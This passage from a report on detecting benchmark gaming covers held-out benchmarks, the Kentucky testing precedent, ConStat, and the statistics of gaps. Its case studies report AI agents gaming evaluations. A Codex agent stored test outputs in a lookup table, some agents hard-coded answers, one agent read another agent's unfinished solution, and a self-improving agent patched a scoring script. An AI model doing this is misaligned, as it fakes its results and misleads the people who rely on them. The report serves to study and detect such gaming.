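The new set passed all four, and the researchers then ran 20 more recent models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. An earlier study had asked these three models to fill in a missing answer option from TruthfulQA. Mistral 7B reproduced the exact text most often, 15% of the time, yet it had the smallest gap of the three. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result illustrates that traces of memorization don't show how much a score has benefited.

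Haimes and colleagues treat their results as conclusive evidence of gaming, which is reasonable for the largest gaps but less secure for the small ones. Their difficulty comparison found no difference between the benchmarks, but its margins of error were as wide as 8 points, so it could have missed a small difference. The old models used in the comparison were also weak, and the team had to give them worked examples and accept more than one answer. New questions that are no harder for a weak model may still be harder for a strong one.

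The standard is still hard to meet. GSM1k, which other researchers wrote to resemble GSM8K, didn't meet it when Haimes and colleagues tested it. Dekoninck and colleagues also suggest that slight differences between GSM1k and GSM8K may explain part of the gaps between models' scores on the two.

A retro-holdout is a second benchmark built to closely resemble the first, so it reproduces the original's biases along with its format. A retro-holdout of TruthfulQA therefore can't reveal a trick that works on every TruthfulQA question. It also takes a lot of work to build, and this one covers only one TruthfulQA category. The team couldn't make a matching set for TruthfulQA's "adversarial" questions, because those were selected by discarding whatever a particular version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available.

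The comparison is also reliable only for models whose training data ends before January 2024, when portions of the new questions appeared on the web. Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors could avoid the reconstruction by keeping some questions private from the start, comparing models on the public and private parts, and retiring the benchmark once a significant gap appears.

### The Kentucky precedent

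Researchers made this kind of comparison with American school tests long before AI developers needed it. In the 1990s, Kentucky held its schools accountable for their results on a state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Samples of its students also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test with much lower stakes. KIRIS corresponds to the training benchmark and NAEP to the held-out one. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether the large gains on KIRIS reflected more learning or inflated scores.

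The design is strong because both tests covered the same state, grade, subject and years, so better teaching or a change in the student population should have affected both. According to Education Week (2008), Koretz expected the two scores to move roughly together. Instead, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP.

Teachers' own explanations support this. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. These are opinions rather than measurements, but the teachers had little reason to belittle their own schools' progress.

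RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* examined gains on the state's test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that this test and the one it was compared with covered different content. Students will naturally improve more on a test that follows their curriculum than on a generic one, so a larger gain on the state test needn't mean that anything is wrong.

Koretz argues that matching a test to the curriculum doesn't protect it from score inflation. Even when every question is well chosen, scores can become inflated if schools neglect other material that matters for the conclusions people draw from the scores (*Education Week*, 2008). Suppose a reading curriculum has 40 parts and the test usually covers the same 25. A school that stops teaching the other 15 can raise its score while its students become worse readers overall. This can happen whenever a test is somewhat predictable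 in its content, format, style or scoring. Kentucky's KIRIS test was based on the state's standards, yet it produced some of the most serious inflation in the research literature. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) makes the general case and recommends relying on several measures.

Reading is a broad skill, so a difference in content between KIRIS and NAEP more easily explains a smaller gain on NAEP than no gain at all. NAEP would have been the wrong check if Kentucky had claimed only that students were mastering the topics on KIRIS, but parents, as Koretz put it, care about "whether your kids can read".

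Later comparisons suggest how large the gap usually is. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite earlier work on 26 states, where scores on the states' own tests rose by 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores between 2003 and 2005. They also compared 628 matched pairs of two-year changes on state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024, excluding the pandemic. State test scores improved by about 0.05 standard deviations more per two years, enough to move a median student to about the 52nd percentile. The researchers don't attribute this excess to inflation, since the state tests' closer match with the state's curriculum would also produce it.

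They also estimated how closely the gains on the two tests correlate once measurement error is removed. A developer should ask the same question about A and B. The correlation was 0.47 for the whole period and 0.61 since 2015, though it could be as high as 0.87 if the state tests contain errors that the main model left out. It was generally lower in reading than in mathematics, perhaps because some state language tests also include writing. These figures mix differences in content with differences in test preparation. Separating the two would require rerunning a state's schools without the pressure to raise scores, which no one can do, but AI developers can run the honest training themselves.

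NAEP is also noisy as a second measure. It tests samples of students, typically about 1,750 per state in each subject and grade, while state tests cover nearly everyone. Since 2015, about 62% of the variation between states in two-year NAEP changes has been measurement error. By combining both tests, Reardon and colleagues could cut the typical error in estimating NAEP's true change from 0.046 standard deviations to 0.022. A developer looking for gaming can't safely use this method, because it assumes the two tests are still related as they were in the past, and gaming would change that relationship.

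Results on the second measure can be questioned too. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998, but the exclusion of some students with disabilities cast doubt on the gain. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded students with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as originally reported. The later rise doesn't validate the KIRIS gains of 1992 to 1994, but it shows that scores can rise after two flat years.

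### A checklist for independence

Before relying on B, a developer can look for its loopholes by exploiting it on purpose. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that a benchmark really measures the simplest way to raise its score, and recommends finding it by training small models on the benchmark or asking a coding agent to look for shortcuts. Doing this with both A and B shows whether the same shortcut works on each. The developer should use a throwaway model for these tests, and the people developing the real model shouldn't see the results, or B will no longer be held out.

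The following conditions describe a distant B. A retro-holdout fails several of them by design.

- **Authors.** Different people wrote B, and they didn't use A as a template. Authors who share a view of what makes a good question tend to leave out the same things.
- **Item source.** B's questions come from different websites, code projects, textbooks or generating models. Dekoninck and colleagues note that a model probably finds questions of its own making easier, so a developer shouldn't test a model on questions it wrote. It also matters how the authors filtered the questions. shash42 imagines a benchmark that keeps only the 30% of questions one model got wrong. That model scores zero, but an equally good model whose mistakes were unrelated would score 70%, with no difference in capability.
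- **Format.** B asks for answers in a different form, but one that still allows the model to use the skill. Two multiple-choice benchmarks may both give away the answer as the odd one out, and shash42 reports that a model can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a benchmark about images, without seeing the images. Phi-2's result on MathQA illustrates the opposite mistake.
- **Grader.** Different code or a different judge scores B. If AI judges score both benchmarks, they should have learned from different people's ratings.
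- **Harness.** Separate software runs B, so that one flaw, such as a readable answer file, can't raise both scores. The model should still have comparable tools and time on each benchmark, and the rules for crashes and unfinished tasks should stay fixed throughout. A harness that silently drops failed tasks can raise a score in the same way as excluding weak students from an exam.

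## How large a gap counts as evidence

A model will rarely score the same on a second benchmark as on the first, even if the second is well chosen. Before treating a gap as evidence of gaming, a developer needs to know how large a gap to expect without gaming. The expected gap depends on how the benchmarks differ and how much their scores vary by chance.

### Why subtracting raw scores misleads

Subtracting the score on B from the score on A is the simplest check, but it misleads whenever one benchmark is harder than the other. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed scores released by Dekoninck and colleagues. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions than on reworded ones, because rewording had made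 the questions harder for every model. Models deliberately trained on the test questions showed no larger gap.

Ceilings can also limit gains, since a model that already scores 92% on B can gain at most 8 points there, however much it learns. The relationship between two benchmarks can change along the scale too, so that a one-point gain on B corresponds to a two-point gain on A among weak models and a half-point gain among strong ones.

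### How ConStat predicts a score

Dekoninck and colleagues built a statistical test, ConStat, to correct for these differences. It uses other models' scores on both benchmarks to predict a model's score on A from its score on B, then compares the prediction with the model's actual score on A.

1. Choose reference models whose scores are probably not inflated, and run them on both benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models from well-known developers and added an imaginary model that guesses at random.
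2. Rank the reference scores on each benchmark separately, then match them by rank: the best score on B with the best on A, the second best with the second best, and so on.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the matched pairs. This is the difficulty-correction function, which converts any score on B into an expected score on A.
4. Subtract the suspect model's expected score on A from its actual score. The result is its excess.
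5. Redraw the reference models and the questions at random, with replacement, and repeat the calculation many times. The spread of the results gives a p-value, which is the probability of an excess at least this large if the model's score were not inflated.

In symbols, let F_A(x) be the share of reference models that score x or lower on A, and define F_B in the same way. Then

expected score on A = F_A⁻¹(F_B(score on B))

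excess = actual score on A − expected score on A

In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on B, which predicts a score of 37% on A. It scores 72% on A, an excess of 35 points, with a p-value of 0.01%. Subtracting the raw scores would give a gap of only 12 points. A model that had not gamed A, scoring 60% on B and 37% on A, would look worse on A than on B, though its results are exactly what the reference models predict. The divergence defined earlier measures the same kind of gap, but as a shortfall on B instead of an excess on A.

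Matching by rank pairs the second-best score on A with the second-best score on B, even if they belong to different models. If the curve were instead fitted to each model's own pair of scores, chance errors would flatten it, and a strong model would then score higher than the curve predicts even without gaming.

Dekoninck and colleagues checked these choices by simulating a model that had not gamed the benchmark 1,000 times in each of several scenarios. Comparing raw scores produced far too many false alarms when B was harder than A. Rescaling each benchmark by the reference models' average and spread failed when the relation between the benchmarks was curved. When they redrew only the questions, not the reference models, the p-values clustered near 0 and 1 because the result depended on which models happened to be in the reference set. Including the random guesser mattered when there were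 only five reference models, all of similar ability, because no other data point fixed the lower end of the curve.

### How well it works

ConStat's main validation used 61 copies of two small models, which the researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. When the comparison test used new questions, ConStat flagged all but one of the copies (98.4%). When it used reworded questions, ConStat flagged 89.1% of the 46 copies that had trained on the original wording. The best rival method, which looks for traces of memorization, flagged 70.5% and 84.8% of the same two groups, even though the researchers had tuned it on clean questions that a real investigator wouldn't have.

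ConStat also estimated the size of the inflation well. Each copy had trained on only half of a benchmark, so the drop in its score on the other half was a separate measure of the inflation. These measurements explained 94% of the variation in ConStat's estimates. One copy of Llama 2 scored 92.1% on the GSM8K questions it had trained on and 79.4 points lower on the rest, and ConStat estimated the inflation at 82.8 points. ConStat failed to detect inflation in one copy, where it estimated 2.3 points and the true figure was about 6.

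All 61 copies had trained on benchmark material, so the experiment measures how often ConStat detects inflation relative to new questions, but not how often it wrongly flags a model. The evidence on false alarms comes mostly from the simulations. Some also comes from the earlier finding that GSM8K models trained on rephrased questions showed no gap on reworded ones, as they should, but that finding covers only four models.

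When Dekoninck and colleagues applied the test to released models in 2024, the excesses were much smaller. Measured against new questions, Mistral 7B had an excess of 8.3 points on GSM8K, Llama 3 70B had 6.6 on a set of science questions, and Yi-34B had 6.5 on HellaSwag. The top three small models on a public leaderboard each had about 7 points on GSM8K, possibly because developers chose among many versions by benchmark score. These models are now old, but their results show that inflation in released models may be only a few points, a range where chance and the choice of correction matter most.

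The correction depends on uncontaminated reference models. If every reference model has seen A's questions, the curve already includes the inflation, and a model with the usual amount of inflation looks normal. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral 7B as a result. They kept two Llama models that the test had also flagged, reasoning that contaminated reference models make the test less likely to flag an uncontaminated model. That is sensible, but it also makes gaming easier to miss.

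The form of the correction can also change the conclusion. Xiao and Cheng took each model's gap between original and reworded questions and subtracted the median gap across 47 released models, which gave Qwen1.5-110B-Chat an excess of 16.4 points on GSM8K. ConStat, using the same released results, gave the same model an excess of 2.8 points with a p-value of 7%. Part of the disagreement may arise because subtracting one median assumes that rewording lowers weak and strong models' scores by the same number of points, whereas ConStat's curve lets the drop vary with the score.

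Xiao and Cheng found that the excess exceeded the detection limit against both reworded and new questions in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. They note that their method can't detect inflation that all the models share.

### A control for a single training run

ConStat suits an outsider comparing finished models. A developer worried about one training run can do better, because they have the starting checkpoint and can train a second copy from it.

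The suspect copy trains on A's tasks. The control copy trains with the same method, learning rate and number of steps, but on data that should help with neither benchmark. Any change in the control copy's scores shows what this amount of training does by itself. The developer then compares the score changes in the two copies.

| Copy | Change on A | Change on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A's tasks | +30 | −10 |
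| Trained on neutral data | 0 | −4 |
| Difference | +30 | −6 |

These invented figures extend the example of the coding model, which started at 50% on both benchmarks. At the earlier rate of two points on B for every three on A, a net gain of 30 points on A should have brought a gain of 20 on B. The score on B had a net fall of 6 points, so the divergence is −26 points instead of −30, and the other four points of the original gap came from training in general. The developer should also measure the two-for-three rate against a neutral run, or the same four points will distort it.

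The control takes extra computing time but need not reduce precision. Both copies start from the same checkpoint, so their starting scores cancel out. The difference between their changes on B is therefore the difference between their final scores, 40% and 46%.

Two further controls test the measurement itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a design by Kaplan (2026) that includes both. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The other is a positive control, a known effect that the method should detect. Here, a developer could score the same checkpoint twice, then train a throwaway copy on A's test questions and confirm that the expected gap appears.

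One control run of each kind is too few to estimate an error rate. Xiao and Cheng's method flagged neither of the two models trained only on a benchmark's legitimate training questions. This is reassuring, but a method that wrongly flags half of all such models would still flag neither of these two a quarter of the time.

### How much of the gap could be chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its authors could have asked, and a different sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

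√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 500 questions and a score near 50%, that is 2.2 percentage points. The divergence involves four such scores: A before and after training, and B before and after. If honest training raises both equally, the divergence is the change on B minus the change on A. Errors in independent scores add as squares, so its standard error is

√(2.24² + 2.24² + 2.24² + 2.24²) ≈ 4.5 points

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points on either side. A real divergence must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 12.5 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The coding model's gap is far larger than that, but a divergence of 6 or 7 points, about the size ConStat found in released models, would usually go undetected.

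The calculation treats the before and after scores as if they came from different questions. In practice the same 500 questions appear both times, and a model usually keeps many of its successes and failures. Miller recommends calculating the change question by question, which removes the part of the error that the two scores share:

SE of change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the model's results before and after training. If 125 of the 500 answers change, about equally in each direction, r is 0.5 and the standard error of the change drops from 3.2 points to 2.2. The table applies this to both benchmarks.

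| Design | Standard error of the divergence | Divergence detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions each, independent scores | 4.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 questions each, paired, 25% of answers change | 3.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 questions each, paired, 10% of answers change | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 2,000 questions each, paired, 25% of answers change | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |

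Pairing works within each benchmark but usually not between A and B, because they contain different questions. Reworded benchmarks are an exception, since each question on B rewords one on A. Xiao and Cheng could therefore detect average gaps of 3.4 to 5.0 points with 659 to 1,032 pairs.

Sampling several answers to each question also helps, because a model that answers the same question twice may be right once and wrong once. In Miller's example with 198 questions, averaging the scores of ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the test on the same questions reduces only the prediction noise. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature,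 the setting that controls randomness in its answers, just to get steadier scores, because this can change the model's behaviour and even increase data noise.

The real error can be larger than these formulas give. Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage or several repairs to one program, and a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group. Miller found that allowing for these groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If a reported error of 4.5 points is 50% too small, the real error is 9 points.

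A small error matters just as much to a developer who wants to show that there is no gap. Failing to find a significant divergence isn't enough, because a small, noisy test rarely finds one. Kaplan's design sets in advance how small an effect must be to be ignored. If a developer sets that limit at 5 points, the whole margin of error must lie between −5 and +5. With independent scores on 500 questions, the margin is 9 points on either side, so even a measured divergence of zero would fail.

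### Repeated training runs

Question-level pairing shows whether one trained checkpoint differs from another, but not whether the training method caused the difference. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a developer controls them with a number called the seed. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych that compared one score from each of two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons came out significant at the 5% level.

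If the divergence varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 4 points, a single run has a seed-related standard error of 4 points, and the average of five runs has one of 4/√5, or about 1.8 points. More runs don't reduce the error from the choice of questions, because every run answers the same ones. The control also needs several seeds, because random error in its result affects every comparison.

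Agents add more variation at test time, because a small difference early in a task can change the steps that follow. Jarmak reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. In Jarmak's own test of two configurations on five tasks, one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035, which was within the margin of error. Most of the original lead came from one task on which the other configuration had scored unusually low.

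When several full training runs would cost too much, a developer can average neighbouring checkpoints from the same run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this made comparisons between models 2.4% more accurate on average across 30 tasks. Averaging removes only the variation between checkpoints, so it can't replace a second run with a different seed.

### What repeated looks do to the error rate

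A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of honest runs if the developer looks once. If a developer checks ten times and each check is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, so the real figure should be lower, though still well above 5%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the effect in simulations of six equally good models, with 200 checks as the answers came in. Two ordinary tests wrongly ranked the models in 30% and 51% of runs, compared with less than 4% with a single planned check. A test designed to stay valid for any number of checks made an error in 1.6% of runs.

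The simplest remedy is to choose one checkpoint in advance for the formal test and treat the others as descriptive. A developer who may stop at any of ten checkpoints can instead test each at the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. With a standard error of 4.5 points, the divergence must then reach about 12.6 points instead of 8.8. Testing several held-out benchmarks and reporting only the worst result also raises the false-alarm rate. So does choosing the checkpoint with the highest score on A, because luck inflates that checkpoint's gain on A.

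### Running measures of divergence

Some researchers measure divergence continuously during training. *Better Call Reward*, the study of a legal model that learned to stop giving answers, defines two such measures. Both compare the proxy reward, which the model is trained on, with a "true" reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer.

The Goodhart Divergence Metric is the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window of recent answers:

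GDM(t) = corr(proxy reward, true reward) over the window ending at t

The window in this experiment was 128 answers. *Better Call Reward* treats a value near 1 as healthy and a value near or below 0 as a warning. The Regret Gap compares the gains since the start of training:

RG(t) = [P(t) − P(0)] − α[T(t) − T(0)]

P and T are smoothed averages of the proxy and true rewards. The constant α is the expected gain in proxy reward per unit gain in true reward. It equals Cov(P, T)/Var(T) over the first tenth of training, when the method assumes that the two rewards still move together.

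At the end of training, the Goodhart Divergence Metric was −0.020 and the Regret Gap was 1.097. Accuracy on 320 test examples had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. With only 128 answers in the window, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, so −0.020 is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation stayed near zero throughout training, which suggests that the proxy was a poor measure of correctness from the start, and that the correlation didn't identify when something went wrong.

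The true reward also reflected little of the collapse. Before training, the model got 50% of all questions right, got 40% wrong and declined to answer the other 10%, for an average true reward of about 0.10. Afterward it got 7.2% right and about 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the true reward fell by only about 0.065, because refusing to answer loses no reward compared with guessing.

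The calibration is doubtful too. The first tenth of training covers about 48 steps, and accuracy had already dropped by a third by step 45. If the relation broke down during that period, α reflects the failure and the method treats it as normal. The experiment also used a single seed. Its true reward measures correctness on the same tasks, so the experiment does not test a second benchmark.

A developer can still adapt the Regret Gap to two benchmarks by substituting the score on A for P and the score on B for T, and taking α from trusted runs. At the two-for-three rate, α is 1.5. The coding model's gap is then 30 − 1.5 × (−10) = 45 points, which is the earlier divergence of −30 converted to A's scale with the sign reversed. A moving correlation is harder to adapt because a developer usually has few checkpoints. With ten checkpoints, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant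 at the 5% level. The correlation also tends toward zero when both scores have stopped improving, even without gaming.

### From a gap to a probability of gaming

A p-value of 1% means that in 1% of honest runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. It doesn't mean that there is a 99% chance of gaming. That probability also depends on how common gaming is and how often it produces such a gap, and Bayes' rule combines these with the p-value.

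Suppose, using invented rates, that 20% of a developer's training runs involve gaming, and that B collapses, by a definition fixed in advance, in 60% of the gamed runs and 10% of the honest ones. The 10% includes collapses with causes other than chance, such as forgetting. For 1,000 runs, these rates give the following results.

| | B collapses | B doesn't collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
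| Honest | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 200 runs with a collapse, 120 were gamed, so a collapse raises the estimated chance of gaming from 20% to 60%. Of the 800 runs without one, 80 were gamed, so the absence of a collapse lowers the estimate to 10%. These changes are large enough to justify reading the model's answers and inspecting the grader, but neither result settles whether a run was gamed.

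The chance that a run was gamed depends heavily on how common gaming is to begin with. If only 5% of runs involve gaming, the same collapse means a 24% chance of gaming. The false alarm rate matters just as much. If a developer checks so many times that 40% of honest runs trigger an alarm, an alarm raises the chance of gaming only from 20% to 38%, even if every gamed run also triggers one.

Few developers know these rates well. Suppose a team does ten control runs without gaming, and the score on B collapses in one. The observed false-alarm rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from less than 1% to about 45%. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of gaming after a collapse could be from about 25% to 98%.

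## Results from training runs where the target benchmark is known

We can only estimate how often a gap means gaming from cases where someone knows exactly what was optimized. Gao and colleagues' gold model and the models that Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated were two such cases, but in both, the researchers introduced the flaw themselves. In most of the experiments below, all from 2026, researchers gave an AI agent a score to raise, let it choose its own methods, and gave it no access to a second measure. The second measure ranges from extra tests of the same program to benchmarks in another field.

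### Hidden tests for the same program

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a visible test suite, which it could run repeatedly as it worked. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while a hidden suite checks the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes every test in both suites. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

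The two test suites are more closely matched than two separate benchmarks would be, because they have the same authors and test the same program against the same specification. Unlike in an ordinary item split, the hidden tests are of a harder kind.

Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, so the hidden tests distinguished them better. Weaker models, as ranked by MMLU, a knowledge test, had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores. Strong models also had large gaps, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under three different search strategies. The gap also grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by 27 or 28 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code (the paper gives both figures). The worst gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over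 25,000. Size is only a rough guide to the gap, as the fitted trend has an R² of 0.21.

One of the largest gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from outright cheating. A Codex agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program looked up its answers in the table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

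Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but that label is too broad, because deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they classified. In a more typical case, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had written separate code for each feature and the pieces couldn't work together. The real compiler, which used no lookup table, still had a 10-point gap, which gives some idea of how much harder the hidden tests are.

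Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite. If agents were merely neglecting whatever the visible tests left out, this should have closed the gap between visible and held-out scores. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. Some agents apparently couldn't do the harder work even when the visible tests required it.

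A gap can also come from something the tests fail to cover, even if nobody set out to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler against the GCC torture suite, a large public set of test programs. Zhao and colleagues ran this compiler on their own tests, and it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures were invalid programs that it compiled when it should have rejected them. The torture suite contains only valid programs, so it gave Claude no feedback on whether the compiler rejected invalid ones. This resembles Koretz's example of a school that neglects the parts of a curriculum the exam never covers.

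The true gap is probably wider, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the torture suite itself. If the compiler passed all 150, as it should have, it passed only about 66% of the other 149.

### Hard-coded answers and held-out recordings

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) used a real app that checks whether users have memorized passages of the Quran. An agent had to write a program that reads a rough speech transcript, identifies the verses the user recited, and splits the transcript by verse. If the recording isn't a recitation, the program should decline to answer. The score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better. A program that always declines scores 2.0.

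In the first of the two studies, the agents optimized their programs on the same 258 recordings used to score them. Claude Code averaged 0.078 over three runs and Codex averaged 0.007. The code explains much of the difference. All three Codex programs contained hardcoded verse numbers (39, 19 and 41 of them), and one matched a particular garbled transcript to its answer. The Claude programs contained no hardcoded verse numbers. Codex was only modestly ahead when the Claude runs stopped after 12 or 13 attempts. It gained the rest of its lead in later attempts, helped by an error report that printed the correct verse numbers.

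This study had no held-out recordings, so it can't show how badly the hard-coded programs would have done on new ones. For the second study, the researchers let the agents optimize on 151 recordings and held out 107. They also removed the answers from the error report, told both agents about the held-out recordings, and isolated each run from the others. Hard-coding disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, it's unclear how much each contributed. Without the printed answers, though, the agents had much less to memorize.

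| Run | Optimized recordings | Held-out recordings | Held-out, leaving out errors in declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex's average gap between the two sets was 0.231 and Claude's was 0.052, but this isn't strong evidence that Codex overfitted more, because most of the difference comes from one recording. Only two of the held-out recordings weren't recitations, so a single mistake on them adds 0.5 to the score, and the second Codex program made one. Without that mistake, Codex's average gap is 0.065.

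On the main task, Codex's programs did better than Claude's on held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. Most of the gain from Codex's extra optimization didn't transfer to these recordings, but the optimization didn't damage the programs. A developer who ranked the two agents by the gap between their target-benchmark and held-out results would have preferred Claude, even though its programs did worse on new recordings.

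The two sets may also have differed in difficulty. In three exploratory runs with another coding tool, Cursor, which made only five to nine attempts per run, every program did 0.06 to 0.08 better on the held-out recordings than on the optimized ones. The researchers had put recordings with known labelling quirks in the optimized set, which may explain part of this difference. If the held-out recordings were easier, a program that wasn't gaming the benchmark should have done better on them, and the gaps in the table are too small.

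The best Codex program has replaced a hand-built one in the app. On the held-out recordings, the Codex program scored 0.079 and the hand-built one scored 0.760. Askarbekuly and colleagues chose the Codex program partly by its held-out score, so that score is no longer an unbiased estimate of its performance on new recordings.

Keeping the recordings away from the agents was also harder than expected. One early Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and an early Claude run started in a folder that contained the test data. The researchers discarded both runs and gave each new agent a fresh copy with no test data on the disk.

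### A self-rewriting agent on four outside benchmarks

A held-out set of recordings tests one program on one task. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the broader comparison this method needs, using several benchmarks that played no part in development. The researchers work at Weco AI, the company behind SpecBench, and were studying their own system, AIDE². AIDE² rewrites the code of a research agent, the software that directs a language model as it proposes, runs and improves solutions to a technical problem. The model's weights stay fixed.

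Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and scored the working ones on a selection benchmark of machine learning, algorithm design and agent design tasks. It kept a rewrite only if its score beat the previous best. Seven did, raising the best score from 0.703 to 0.778. The scores came from data the agent couldn't see while it worked on a task. This guards against one kind of gaming, and about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a score had beaten the current best on the visible data. But AIDE² used the scores on hidden data to choose which rewrites to keep, so the selection benchmark is still the training benchmark.

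The researchers then ran the starting version and two of its successors on four outside benchmarks. The successors, 47 and 85, are numbered after the steps that produced them. The figures after ± are standard errors. Those in the last column assume that the errors in the two versions' scores are independent.

| Benchmark | Start | Version 47 | Version 85 | Change from 47 to 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
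| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | +77 ± 28 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research), % | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 1.6 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | −0.008 ± 0.012 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | −0.005 ± 0.006 |

All four scores rose by at least 2.5 standard errors between the starting version and version 85. That is good evidence of transfer, especially on WeatherBench 2, because none of the selection tasks involved weather forecasting. Both later versions found the same kind of improvement to the forecasting model in all three runs, while the starting version found a comparable improvement in at most one run.

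Version 85 beat version 47 on the selection benchmark but scored lower on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. Noise is enough to explain both drops, since each is smaller than its standard error. If the two versions were equally good, a drop at least as large would occur about a quarter of the time on MLE-Bench and a fifth of the time on WeatherBench 2. Srikanth and colleagues suggest instead that some unevenness is natural when a system selects on a mixture of tasks, which may be true but isn't needed to explain these drops.

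These results don't rule out a real loss either. On MLE-Bench, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.032 to +0.016, and a loss of 0.032 would erase more than half of version 47's gain. With only three runs per task, the standard errors are rough estimates. The safest reading is that the later rewrites clearly helped on ALE-Bench, and that the other three benchmarks were too noisy, or too close to their limit, to show whether the rewrites helped there.

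There are two reasons to expect the later gains to transfer only partly to other benchmarks. First, AIDE² kept whichever version scored highest, so some of the rise on the selection benchmark is luck. Second, version 85 includes a patch for a faulty scoring script that had failed every test case in a task whenever one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, and it seems to have been sensible. But repairing a task's scoring can raise the score on that task without making the agent better at research, and that gain would not carry over to an outside benchmark.

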